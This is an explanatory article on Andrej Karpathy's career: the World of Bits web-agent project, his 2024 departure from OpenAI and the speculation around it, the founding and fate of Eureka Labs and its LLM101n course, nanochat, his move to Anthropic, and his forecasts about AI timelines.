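# Andrej Karpathy's departure from OpenAI in February 2024 and the founding of Eureka Labs

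## Who is Andrej Karpathy, and what did they work on at OpenAI?

Andrej Karpathy is a Slovak-Canadian AI researcher and teacher who was a founding member of OpenAI in 2015, led computer vision work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, and returned to OpenAI in February 2023. Karpathy left again in February 2024, started the education company Eureka Labs that July, and took a research post at Anthropic in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Karpathy is probably as well known for explaining those models to outsiders as for helping to build them.

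According to their personal website, Karpathy was a doctoral student at Stanford from 2011 to 2015, working under the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li on neural networks for images and language. A neural network is a program that runs on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly with each example until the program produces the right output. Karpathy also designed Stanford's first course on neural networks, CS231n, and was its main instructor. The class grew from 150 students in 2015 to 330 in 2016 and 750 in 2017, which makes Karpathy's later decision to found a school less surprising.

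### An agent for web pages

In 2016, OpenAI was a small nonprofit, and much of its research applied reinforcement learning (RL) to games. In RL, a system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system's weights to make whatever led to a good score more likely. This doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the right move, but it does require a way to score the result. Games come with a score and code can be tested automatically, so both suit RL better than good writing, which is much harder to score. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy's example of a reward that a machine can verify is "unit tests passed yes or no", where unit tests are small automatic checks on a piece of code.

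In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called the period of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karpathy defines as a system that does any economically valuable task at human level or better, and Karpathy could not see how games would lead to it. A better target seemed to be something like an accountant, a system that does office work in the real digital world. Karpathy was recalling this nine years later, but it fits what Karpathy was building in 2016.

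That work belonged to a larger project, OpenAI's *Universe*, a software platform released on 5 December 2016. Universe let an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, use a computer roughly as a person does, with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agent received the image on a screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels and sent back keystrokes, pointer movements and clicks. A separate channel carried the reward. Because the connection ran over VNC, an ordinary protocol for controlling a distant computer, the agent needed no access to a program's internals, and OpenAI could turn almost any game or website into a training environment. Games still made up most of the first release, which included a thousand Flash games, though only 100 of them had a reward function.

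The web part was called World of Bits, and OpenAI credited it to Karpathy, Tianlin Shi, Linxi Fan, Jonathan Hernandez and Percy Liang. It began with 80 toy tasks, which ranged in difficulty from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. The team had also started on more realistic tasks. In one, the agent got the details of a flight and had to find it through a booking site's search form. It worked on a recording of the site so that it would not reserve real seats. Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review at the time that these browser tasks could inspire an AI able to do many everyday chores.

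Websites are hard to train agents on because they change from day to day and do not provide rewards. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers write tasks as plain questions and then demonstrate, with keyboard and mouse on the real site, how to find the answers. The team stored the web traffic from those sessions to make an offline copy of each site that behaved the same way every time. They trained agents by behavioural cloning (copying the human demonstrations) and by reinforcement learning. The agents could do a range of the tasks, but the researchers wrote in a closing passage, reprinted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, that "the gap between agents and humans remains large".

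### Why it failed

Karpathy explained to Patel that the project came "way too early". The agent started out knowing nothing, so it could only press keys and click at random until something earned a reward, which almost never happens on a web page. For example, a random click lands on a 100-by-30-pixel button on a Universe screen about once in 260 tries. A task that needs three such clicks in a row, with no mistake in between, succeeds by luck about once in 18 million attempts, and a task that needs five succeeds about once in a trillion. (The sizes are only for illustration, and a forgiving task would be easier.) RL has nothing to reinforce until the first success, which researchers call the problem of sparse rewards. Karpathy said you "burn a forest" computing and never get anything off the ground.

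OpenAI's researchers recognised this difficulty from the start, writing in the Universe announcement that RL met "difficult exploration problems" on some browser tasks and that behavioural cloning from human demonstrations could solve them. Agents that began by imitating people did learn something, at least on simple pages, so Karpathy's later remark that "you just won't learn" is best read as being about RL from scratch.

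According to Karpathy, the project lacked an underlying large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. LLMs are the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of making an LLM, the network processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts what comes next at each point. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights according to how wrong each prediction was. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining does two quite different things. It gives the model a great deal of knowledge, and it teaches the model general procedures for recognising and continuing patterns, which let it adapt to whatever text it is given without further changes to its weights.

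A model trained on millions of web pages already has some grasp of what a departure date is and what tends to follow a click on "Search", and a web agent can use both. If it gets each of the three clicks right half the time, it finishes the task about once in eight attempts, compared with once in 18 million for an agent starting from scratch. That gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to learn from, which is why Karpathy would build the language model first and train the agent on top of it. He also describes pretraining as imitation of humans through what they have put on the internet, which makes it distantly related to the behavioural cloning that helped agents learn some of the 2016 browser tasks.

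Later work supports the diagnosis fairly well. *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models* describes WebGUM, an agent that combines a pretrained language model with an image-reading network and learns from a large set of demonstrations. WebGUM outperformed humans on MiniWoB, a benchmark that grew out of the small World of Bits pages. This supports Karpathy's point about the language model, but because WebGUM wasn't trained with RL, the result doesn't show whether RL would then have worked.

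OpenAI itself provided better evidence on RL. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which can click and type on websites on a user's behalf. Casey Chu, a member of the team, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2". Chu explained that, in the same order as Karpathy's, the model had to be good enough to complete basic tasks before any RL, and that getting it there had taken two or perhaps three years.

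But when the interviewer asked what had changed since the first World of Bits, Chu named scale, not language in particular, and guessed at something like 100,000 times more computation across pretraining and RL. The two explanations overlap, since some of the extra computation went into pretraining. On the arithmetic above, though, scale without pretraining would not have done much, because 100,000 times more random attempts would get an agent with no pretraining only about two more correct clicks in a row.

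Karpathy now sets a higher bar for the word "agent" than the 2016 project did. In the Patel interview, it means something close to "an employee or an intern" whom you would hire to work with you. In a blog post about the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) pointed out that this differs from Willison's preferred definition. Forecasts of when agents will arrive depend heavily on the definition used.

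### Tesla, and the return to OpenAI

Karpathy left OpenAI for Tesla in June 2017 as director of AI, reporting to Elon Musk. Karpathy led the computer vision team for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which uses neural networks to interpret what the car's cameras see. According to Karpathy, the team labelled the training data, trained the networks and ran them on Tesla's own chip, all in-house. Karpathy also worked "very briefly" on the Optimus robot. In July 2022, after a sabbatical of several months, Karpathy announced the departure from Tesla. The slow progress of self-driving later shaped Karpathy's forecasts for AI in general.

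On 9 February 2023, Karpathy announced his return to OpenAI. While he was away, the company had moved from games to language models. ChatGPT had been out for a little over two months, and GPT-4 was released the following month.

Karpathy's work there over the next year is poorly documented. The first-hand account consists of two differing lines on Karpathy's personal website. In a copy of the site from January 2025, Karpathy described the period as "Built a small team, improved GPT-4 on ChatGPT." In the current version, Karpathy writes about building "a new team working on midtraining and synthetic data generation". Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and final tuning in which a model continues learning to predict text, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen set. Synthetic data is training material produced by a model rather than by people.

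The two lines are compatible, because midtraining on good synthetic data is one way to improve a model such as GPT-4. The older line may describe the purpose of the work and the newer one the method, but Karpathy does not say so explicitly. There is no public record of who was on the team, how large it was, or which changes to ChatGPT came from it.

The one official trace of Karpathy's work that year is in the credits of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on a model released three months after Karpathy left. The credits list Karpathy as a core contributor under "Language", but not as a lead. Some of the year's work therefore probably went into GPT-4o. The listing is weak evidence for anything more specific, because it contains about two hundred names in alphabetical order, with no description of what each person did. The credits also don't help identify the team, because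 they have headings for pretraining and post-training but none for midtraining.

When Karpathy left, the technology news site The Information reported that Karpathy had been working on an AI assistant in close collaboration with OpenAI's research chief, Bob McGrew. Other outlets repeated this, including Analytics Insight in *OpenAI Loses Founding Member Andrej Karpathy*. The Decoder's *Leading AI researcher Andrej Karpathy leaves OpenAI* also mentioned a rumour of a personal assistant like JARVIS, the talking computer in the *Iron Man* films. Karpathy did not mention such a product in the two lines describing the work. "An AI assistant" may have been an outsider's description of ChatGPT, in which case the accounts agree, but that is a guess. Karpathy's wording deserves more weight than a rumour about what the team worked on, even though it is brief and the surviving versions date from after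 the departure.

The assistant may be connected with World of Bits, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Information also reported that OpenAI was preparing software to automate complex work on a computer, such as filling out expense reports and entering them into accounting software. This closely resembles the accountant Karpathy had wanted to build in 2016. The dates also fit, because the two or three years of preparation that Chu described in July 2025 would have begun before or during Karpathy's second stay. However, the summary of the story in Best of AI's *OpenAI Researcher Andrej Karpathy Departs* (2024) includes both the assistant and the automation software but contains no claim that they were one project or that Karpathy worked on both.

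A talk that Karpathy gave on agents, apparently in June 2023, is weak evidence to the contrary. According to Video Highlight's *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!*, a machine-generated summary, Karpathy said that OpenAI understood language model training very thoroughly, but that a new paper on agents still drew interest because its ideas had not been explored much. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI had no great head start on agents four months after Karpathy returned, though it could have begun such a project in the eight months before Karpathy left.

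## Why did Karpathy leave OpenAI in February 2024?

Karpathy probably left because he wanted to work on his own projects, outside any large AI company. His brief public explanation at the time is compatible with that, but it describes his plans more than his reasons. Many people suspected that he left because of the fight over control of OpenAI three months earlier, but the evidence for that is thin and circumstantial.

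Karpathy left OpenAI on Monday, 12 February 2024. The Information broke the news, and he confirmed it in a post on X on Tuesday, 13 February, after people had already begun to speculate. The Reuters report *OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy departs firm* (Ghosh and Dastin, 2024) gives the same two dates.

### What Karpathy said

Karpathy wrote that "nothing 'happened'" and that his departure was "not a result of any particular event, issue or drama". Taken literally, his statement rules out a single trigger but not a reason that built up slowly, such as a growing wish to work independently.

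He then praised OpenAI, calling the past year "really great", the people wonderful and the roadmap "very exciting" in the text that Storyboard18 printed. Departing employees often praise their employers, but OpenAI's had an unusual incentive to do so. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in a passage that Willison quotes, that the company's exit agreement forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging the ban. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars. There is no public record of whether Karpathy signed.

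The agreement could explain why Karpathy didn't complain, but it explains his enthusiasm less well, because a departing employee could comply by saying nothing. William Saunders, for example, resigned three days after Karpathy and answered "no comment" when asked why. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI also told former staff in May 2024 that it would not enforce the ban, and in a long interview about two years later Karpathy still described no quarrel with the company.

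Near the end of the post, Karpathy wrote that his immediate plan was "to work on my personal projects and see what happens". VentureBeat quoted the next line, which hinted that long-time followers might guess what the projects would be. Neowin's *One of OpenAI founders quits again, denies any behind-scene-drama* reported that further comments on X suggested more YouTube videos. The plan is the easiest part of the post to check, since Karpathy did go on to work on his own projects and founded Eureka Labs five months later.

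OpenAI's account was equally undramatic. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that another senior researcher had taken over Karpathy's responsibilities (Brownell, 2024, *Slovak-Canadian researcher Andrej Kaparthy leaves OpenAI*). According to McKay's *Andrej Karpathy Leaves OpenAI to Pursue Personal Projects*, this person had worked alongside Karpathy. Having a successor ready makes a sudden walkout a little less likely. So does the date, a year and three days after Karpathy announced his return, though that could be a coincidence.

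### The board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, took part. Three days later Sutskever said he deeply regretted it and, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023), threatened to quit unless the board resigned. Most of the staff signed a letter making the same threat. Altman returned within days, and three board members who had focused on the safety of AGI lost their seats.

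When Karpathy, another founding member, left in February, reporters looked for a connection to the crisis. Al-Sibai, in *Bye Bye Birdy*, called his exit the first major staff shakeup since the crisis. Gizmodo (2024) wrote that it was "fairly obvious that something is going on" with OpenAI's researchers, citing Karpathy's exit and Sutskever's unclear position at the company. Gizmodo later listed Karpathy among people who had left over safety, but offered little evidence beyond the fact that he had studied under Fei-Fei Li, whom it called "another outspoken AI safety advocate". None of these outlets had a source who said the crisis drove Karpathy out.

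Karpathy's public comment during the crisis is mild evidence that he didn't leave in protest at Altman's return. He wrote on X that he liked and respected Altman, that most of OpenAI seemed to feel the same, and that the board had passed up its chance to explain itself. He might still have lost confidence in how the company was governed, but he didn't say so.

The best evidence for a connection is that Karpathy's name was missing from the staff letter when it had 702 signatures, from a staff of about 770. The final count was reportedly 737, so he could have been among the 35 people who signed later. Sherwood News observed that many of the prominent people who left OpenAI over the following year had not signed, although turnover among the staff as a whole was low.

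By late September 2024, at least 19 of the 68 people missing from the 702-name version had left, or 28%. Of the first 505 people to sign, at least 24 had left, or about 5%. But 11 of the 19 had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it, and several of them had well-known disagreements with the company. Excluding those 11 leaves 8 departures, including Karpathy's, among at most 57 people, or about 14%.

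One in seven is still well above one in twenty, so a missing signature seems to be correlated with leaving, even outside the safety teams. But the group is only eight people, including staff from recruiting, finance and marketing, some of whom may have been offline that weekend.

It is also hard to infer what someone thought of the board from a missing signature. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher who did not sign, agreed that the board should have resigned but objected to details of the letter, such as its failure to ask for an independent new board. He also described pressure to sign, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. Karpathy could have had similar objections, or might just have disliked signing open letters. His missing signature is a reason to take the board explanation seriously, but it doesn't make that explanation likely.

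### How others explained leaving

Some people who left in 2024 did connect their departure to the crisis. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, told Fortune (2024) that concerns about the company's culture had begun before November 2023, but that the removal of the three safety-focused board members more or less settled the matter. He left in April, five months after the crisis, so Karpathy's three-month delay isn't evidence against a link. He had refused to sign the exit agreement and was free to speak.

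Karpathy's departure contrasts most sharply with that of Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team. When Leike resigned in May, he wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI's leaders thanked Leike and published a defence of their approach, part of which Fortune (2024) reprinted. Karpathy's statement did not mention safety, and he called OpenAI's roadmap exciting.

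Sutskever's farewell was much closer to Karpathy's. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that Sutskever quit in May, just before Leike. He expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AGI and said he was leaving for a personally meaningful project. His farewell did not hint that he had helped to fire the chief executive six months earlier. Karpathy's friendly tone is therefore weak evidence that the crisis played no part in his exit.

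John Schulman, another founder, left for Anthropic in August to concentrate on alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) and hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), his departure left three of the 11 founders at the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned in September, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration. Palazzolo and Huang reported in *A Flurry of Leadership Departures at OpenAI; Meta Flexes Its Advantage* that Bob McGrew, with whom Karpathy had reportedly worked closely, was leaving too.

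### Working outside the labs

The best evidence that Karpathy wanted to be independent is a talk he gave to startup founders in March 2024, about five weeks after he left. In the talk, Sequoia's *Making AI accessible with Andrej Karpathy and Stephanie Zhan*, he said he cared "not about any one specific company" but about a healthy ecosystem with many startups. He was hesitant about "five megacorps taking over", especially because AGI would magnify their power.

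Zhan, the interviewer, had asked a somewhat leading question. She told Karpathy that he cared most about wider access to AI, then asked what would give the next chapter of his life meaning. He agreed with her description and said he had to think more about the megacorps. He did not give any of this as his reason for leaving. Later in the talk, an audience member asked what would make the ecosystem more vibrant. Karpathy said that plenty of people were building the technology, but far fewer were "building the ramps" that help others understand it. The personal projects he had in mind fit that second description.

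In the same talk, Karpathy may have made a mild complaint about OpenAI. He spoke at length about how Elon Musk runs companies, with small, highly technical teams, few managers, and a chief executive who talks directly to engineers. He said anyone who then goes to "a normal company" misses aspects of that, and he had joined OpenAI after Tesla. But he spoke about OpenAI's strategy without hostility, describing a platform on which other companies could build, and missing Musk's style is hardly enough to explain quitting.

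Karpathy made a much fuller case for independence in a No Priors podcast interview that Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, dates to 20 March 2026. The host, Sarah Guo, asked why he wasn't doing his research at a frontier lab, with far more computing power and a team of colleagues. Karpathy first argued that people at the labs expect AI to change humanity dramatically and also stand to get rich from it, which gives them a stake in how the public discussion goes. He said OpenAI's founders had set out to solve this problem, and that it was "still not fully resolved".

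He said that nobody at a lab forces employees to speak a certain way, but that there are things they can't say and things the organisation would like them to say, and that they notice the "strange side-eyes" if they don't go along. He felt "a bit more aligned with humanity" outside the labs. He also doubted how much an employee could influence a lab once the stakes became really high, because an employee can contribute ideas but isn't in charge.

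OpenAI's staff did have a great deal of influence during the November 2023 crisis, when their threat to leave helped bring Altman back. But they had it because more than 700 of them were pushing for the same thing. A single researcher who disagreed with the other 700 would have had almost none, which is closer to the situation Karpathy was worried about.

This is a good argument for working outside a lab, but it's weaker evidence of why Karpathy left in February 2024. Guo was asking about the present, two years after the exit, and Karpathy did not say that these considerations had led him to leave. He may have worked some of them out afterwards. But part of the argument hadn't changed since the Sequoia talk, five weeks after he left. In 2026 he again worried about centralisation, wished there were more frontier labs, and didn't want the important decisions made "behind closed doors with two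 or three people". Since his concern about centralisation lasted from that talk to 2026, he probably already had it when he left.

He also recalled going around OpenAI telling colleagues that if they succeeded, they would have built automation for Altman or the board and would all be out of a job. He called the prospect unnerving, but didn't say whether he had these conversations during his first or second period there.

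Karpathy also saw a drawback to staying outside the labs. They are opaque, and he thought people who can't see what the labs are doing gradually lose touch, and their judgment starts "to drift". He admitted this made him nervous, and thought the ideal was to go back and forth between the labs and independent work. If he already thought that way in 2024, he could have left OpenAI without a falling-out. He returned to a lab two months after the interview, joining Anthropic's pretraining team, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported.

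## What was Eureka Labs meant to be, and what became of it?

Eureka Labs was Karpathy's attempt to build a school in which an AI system would tutor every student. He announced the company on 16 July 2024. By October 2025 he had concluded that nobody could yet build the tutor he wanted, and he was planning a more ordinary school with human assistants. When he joined Anthropic in May 2026, Eureka Labs had published some teaching code but had not finished its first course.

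Willison (2024), in *Introducing Eureka Labs*, reprinted a post in which Karpathy called the company the culmination of about two decades of interest in AI and education. His teaching began with YouTube tutorials on Rubik's cubes and went on to CS231n at Stanford, but his work combining AI and education had been only "side quests" alongside a real job. With Eureka Labs, that work would become his real job.

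### The plan of July 2024

Eureka Labs (2024) opened its announcement by describing an ideal way to learn physics, in which you work through excellent course materials with the physicist Richard Feynman beside you to explain each step. Hardly anyone can learn this way. Tutors who know the subject deeply, love it, teach well, have endless patience and speak the student's language are rare, and they "cannot personally tutor all 8 billion of us on demand".

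Giving everyone even an ordinary tutor looks infeasible. If everyone on Earth had a one-hour private lesson each week, and each tutor gave thirty, the world would need about 270 million tutors.

Eureka Labs proposed to divide teaching between a human expert, who would write the course, and an AI teaching assistant, which would guide each student through it. Writing a course takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million take it, but guidance has to be repeated for each student. The shortage of good teachers therefore matters most for guidance, which software could provide to any number of students at once. A common platform would host a whole curriculum of such courses.

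If the plan succeeded, Eureka Labs expected education to expand in "reach", with more people learning any one subject, and in "extent", with each person learning more subjects than they could unassisted. The plan depended on the assistant, but the company wrote very little about how it would work. Digital Trends noted at the time that the company had not said what the first course would cost, when it would come out, or whether the company had studied how effective this kind of teaching was.

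### LLM101n

The first course was LLM101n, an undergraduate-level class in which students would train their own small language model. Eureka Labs described the model as very similar to a smaller version of the teaching assistant. The company planned to put the materials online and to have groups of students take the course together, some online and some in person.

Karpathy's outline, which survives on Ecosyste.ms' *LLM101n* page, has 17 chapters and the subtitle "Let's build a Storyteller". Students would build a working web app, similar to ChatGPT, that could write and illustrate little stories. They would code it from scratch in Python, C and CUDA (Nvidia's system for programming its chips), and would need very little prior knowledge of computer science.

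The course starts with a bigram model, little more than a lookup table that gives the probability of each possible next letter after a given letter. The second chapter covers backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error so that training can adjust the weights. Students then replace the lookup table with a neural network and build up to the transformer, the type of network behind modern LLMs. Later chapters cover training on many chips at once, preparing data, and turning a model that continues text into one that answers questions.

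In the interview with Patel, Karpathy explained this order. He tries to arrange a subject as a ramp, in which each idea depends only on the ones before it, and he shows students a problem before its solution. For example, a model that sees only one letter at a time writes bad names, and a student who has watched it do so can guess that it needs to see more letters. Karpathy thinks students should get to guess first, because they appreciate the answer more after trying to find it.

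Eureka Labs published parts of the course. A November 2024 copy of the company's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, lists four small modules. The company had last updated the most recent one on 11 September. In *ngram*, students build a model that learns from 32,032 first names by counting which characters follow which. According to the module's notes, GPT is "just" a very large version of this model, except that it calculates the odds with a neural network instead of counting. *micrograd* teaches backpropagation with a version of a program Karpathy had written earlier, whose core is about 100 lines long. The other two modules cover a simple neural network and the tensor, the grid of numbers that such programs work on.

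Together, the four modules match roughly the first three chapters and one topic from the appendix. The outline hasn't changed since 1 August 2024, about two weeks after the launch. Karpathy archived it, which makes it read-only, and added a notice that "this course does not yet exist".

### The Korean tutor

By October 2025 Karpathy had changed his mind about the AI assistant. When Patel asked how he would automate a good tutor, he answered that at AI's current capability, "you don't". He expected many people to build useful tutors by prompting an LLM, but to him these felt "a bit like slop".

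Karpathy's standard came from learning Korean. He first studied alone on the internet, then joined a class of about ten people in Korea, then switched to a private tutor. After a very short conversation, she understood what he did and didn't know. She asked questions that revealed how he was thinking, then gave him material that was neither too hard nor trivial. Karpathy said he felt like "the only constraint to learning", because only his own ability to memorise held him back. He said that no LLM could fully do what she did, and that they were "not even close".

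Karpathy agreed that ChatGPT was valuable for learning. It can explain a point of grammar to a student who asks. But the tutor's skill was mostly in finding out what to explain. Students who have misunderstood something often don't know to ask about it, so a system that waits for questions will tend to miss the most important gaps in their understanding.

Karpathy compared the situation to his past work as a computer vision consultant, when his most useful advice to a company was often not to use AI. He now had something "a bit more conventional" in mind for Eureka Labs. He would hire a small team of teaching assistants for LLM101n, and later faculty for subjects he didn't know well. He compared the school to Starfleet Academy, the elite college in *Star Trek*, and imagined students attending a physical campus full-time. A lower tier would offer course materials online and maybe an LLM assistant.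 He called this tier "a bit more gimmicky" but accessible to 8 billion people. Patel said Karpathy was basically inventing college from first principles.

The new plan gave up most of the original solution to the scarcity of good teachers. In 2024, the AI assistant was supposed to give everyone something like Feynman as a tutor. Under the 2025 plan, people who could come in person would get the best teaching, and almost everyone else would get the gimmicky tier. Humans would guide the students, while AI helped Karpathy write the course. He said he was working much faster than when he built CS231n.

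He regarded this as a stage, and thought that some of the teaching assistants could become AIs over time and that an AI might eventually design courses much better than he could. He was also judging the models of autumn 2025, so his verdict is not good evidence about what an AI tutor could do a year later.

### Do students need a human?

Annette Vee, an associate professor of English at the University of Pittsburgh who studies AI and other writing technologies, had a more basic objection. In *AI Pioneers Want Bots to Replace Human Teachers*, an article for The Conversation, Vee (2024) described Eureka Labs as the latest of many attempts by tech entrepreneurs to transform education. In a passage that downes.ca reprinted, Vee wrote that many high-tech solutions to teaching problems had fizzled because students have long resisted machines, "however sophisticated", and prefer to connect with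 and be inspired by other people.

A human would have written each Eureka Labs course, so the company wasn't proposing to replace teachers altogether. But students would have spent much of their time with the assistant, so the objection still applies. The failure of earlier teaching machines is fairly weak evidence for it, because those machines, unlike the assistant, couldn't hold a conversation.

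Vee's argument that learners also need another person to motivate them is harder to dismiss. Karpathy thinks people give up on learning because the material is too hard or too easy for them, which he calls a technical problem. His Korean lessons fit both explanations, because his tutor was a human who also chose the right material. His class had a human teacher too, and he still found private lessons far better, so having a human teacher was not enough by itself. But he has never had a machine tutor as skilled as his human one, and he might not have worked as hard for a machine.

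A trial could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly assigning students a human or an AI tutor for the same material, then testing them later without help. Eureka Labs never released a tutor that anyone could test this way.

Vee also worried that if one bot taught millions of students, they might all think alike. That concern is awkward for Karpathy, who had worried a few months earlier about a handful of companies controlling AI but now wanted to build the one obvious place to learn a subject. Publishing the code openly helps somewhat, since other teachers can change it.

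### nanochat

Karpathy's largest project for the course was nanochat, a small open-source system similar to ChatGPT, which he released on 13 October 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?*, described it as a project for his education startup. Karpathy wrote in the original documentation on GitHub's *nanochat* page that it would become the capstone project of LLM101n.

The program has 8,304 lines of code and covers every stage from raw text to a chat window. A student rents a machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for about $24 an hour and starts a single script. The run in Karpathy's documentation took 3 hours and 51 minutes, which comes to about $92. According to *nanochat* (Willison, 2025), the resulting model has about 561 million parameters (weights). It is pretrained on about 24 gigabytes of educational web text, then trained on 568,000 examples that include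 conversations and exam questions, and finally on a smaller set of 21,400.

The model performs poorly. It scored 31.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%, and solved fewer than 5% of a set of school maths problems, or about 8% after optional reinforcement learning. Karpathy compared it to a kindergartener. When Willison asked a copy about dogs, it replied as if it were a veterinary doctor who had worked with more than 1,000 of them. A larger version with 1.9 billion parameters, which cost about $800 and took 33 hours to train, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but was far behind the models of 2025.

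The quality of the answers hardly matters for teaching, though. Students can read all of the code, change it and see what happens. The code is also short enough to paste into a much better LLM and ask questions about, as Karpathy recommended. This gives students a crude form of the assistant from the 2024 plan, but they still have to work out for themselves what they don't understand.

By spring 2026 nanochat had become more of a research tool. On the newer version of its GitHub page, Karpathy called it an "experimental harness" for training LLMs and no longer mentioned LLM101n or Eureka Labs. He kept a leaderboard of how quickly the code could train a model as good as GPT-2. The best time fell from about three hours in late January to two hours in early March. The two-hour run cost about $48, compared with roughly $43,000 to train the original GPT-2 in 2019. Most of the work now went into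 pretraining, the stage he would soon work on at Anthropic.

### Education against disempowerment

Patel asked Karpathy why he was building a school instead of an AI lab. Karpathy said he felt "some amount of determinism" about what the labs were doing. He could help them, but he didn't think he would "uniquely improve" the result. His big fear was that AI would advance while humanity stood aside and lost control over events, as in *WALL-E* or *Idiocracy*, two films about humans in decline. He thought he could do more about that through education.

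The first half of this argument is plausible. If Karpathy turns down a job at a lab, another strong researcher will probably take it, but far fewer people can explain backpropagation to a beginner in 100 lines of code.

It is less clear how education would keep people in control, since an AI that is better than people at everything wouldn't need their help, however well educated they are. Karpathy expects a transitional period in which people who understand a lot can stay involved and "advance things". But when Patel pressed him on whether this would last, he conceded that in the long term it was "a bit of a losing game".

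He offered a different reason to learn in that later period. People still go to the gym even though machines do the heavy lifting, because exercise is enjoyable, healthy and attractive, and he thinks they will go to school for similar reasons. With a perfect tutor, anyone might speak five languages. This is an appealing picture of life after AGI, but learning would give people no more power than being fit does.

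Karpathy's later doubts about the influence of lab employees suggest that, even during the transition, understanding AI doesn't necessarily give people control over it. A well-informed public might have more influence because of its numbers, but it would have to act through politics, which LLM101n, a programming course, doesn't teach.

Timing is also a problem. Karpathy was waiting for AI that could understand a student as well as his Korean tutor did. If that takes very capable AI, an AI tutor may not be ready until the transitional period is already ending, too late to help many people keep up.

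### The move to Anthropic

On 19 May 2026, seven months after the Patel interview, Karpathy announced that he was joining Anthropic. Axios reported that he would help start a team that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to speed up pretraining research. He wrote that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative" and that he was excited to "get back to R&D". He added that he was still "deeply passionate about education" and planned to return to it "in time".

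This is a clear change from October, when he doubted he could add much at a lab. The new job may have suited him better than an ordinary research post, because in March he had run autoresearch, an experiment in which an agent improved a small model's training code unattended. But the job is also in tension with his fear of disempowerment, because if Claude takes over more of the research, there will be less time during which people who understand AI can help shape it.

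Some of his followers also disliked the move because he used to teach people to build models from scratch and now promoted a closed product, according to complaints quoted in *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职* (henry, 2026), a Chinese article on rumours that he had already quit. Karpathy denied the rumours on 26 July, according to *社交媒体删除Anthropic工作简介引发离职猜测，卡帕西回应* (于, 2026).

By the time Karpathy joined Anthropic, Eureka Labs had publicly released only the announcement, the LLM101n outline and the four modules. Nanochat could also be counted, though Karpathy released it under his own name. He had also made popular teaching videos, including *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, but he lists them as work for his own YouTube channel. The AI teaching assistant, the common platform and the groups of students never appeared.

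SourcePulse's *LLM101n by karpathy* page from May 2026 describes the course as a syllabus with no runnable code. The outline still attracted interest on GitHub, where the number of users who had starred (bookmarked) it rose from 32,941 in March 2025 to 37,263 in June 2026. However, Good First Issue's *karpathy repositories* page shows no change to the outline since August 2024. In June 2026 the company's website still consisted of the original announcement, in which Eureka Labs said it was "heads down building LLM101n".

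## What has Karpathy said about AI timelines and risk, and has it held up?

In October 2025 Karpathy forecast that AGI and agents good enough to employ were both about a decade away. Within two months he had changed his mind about what agents could do in programming, where the forecast now looks much too slow. It's still unclear whether he was right about AGI, and he doesn't seem to have given a new date. He worries most that people will gradually stop understanding AI systems and lose control of them. He expects the economy to keep growing at about its usual rate throughout.

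### About a decade

Karpathy told Patel that it was more accurate to speak of "the decade of agents" than to call 2025 the year of agents, as some people in the industry had. He used coding agents such as Claude Code every day and found them impressive, but he thought nobody would give one an intern's work because "they just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, and could not operate a computer properly.

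The models also lacked continual learning. Unlike an intern, who retains what they learn from day to day, a model starts every session with the same weights and keeps nothing from the last one unless someone feeds the text back in. Karpathy suspects that people transfer the day's experience into something like the brain's weights while they sleep, and he said LLMs have no equivalent.

Another reason came from his work on nanochat. He had written an unusual routine for sharing results between eight chips, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that they were "not very good at code that has never been written before". Patel noted that many forecasts of rapid progress depend on AI automating AI research, which needs that kind of code. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were longer.

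When Patel asked why he hadn't said one year or fifty, Karpathy admitted that his ten-year figure was an intuition. He had watched people make AI predictions for about 15 years, and the remaining problems seemed difficult but solvable. Averaging it out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me".

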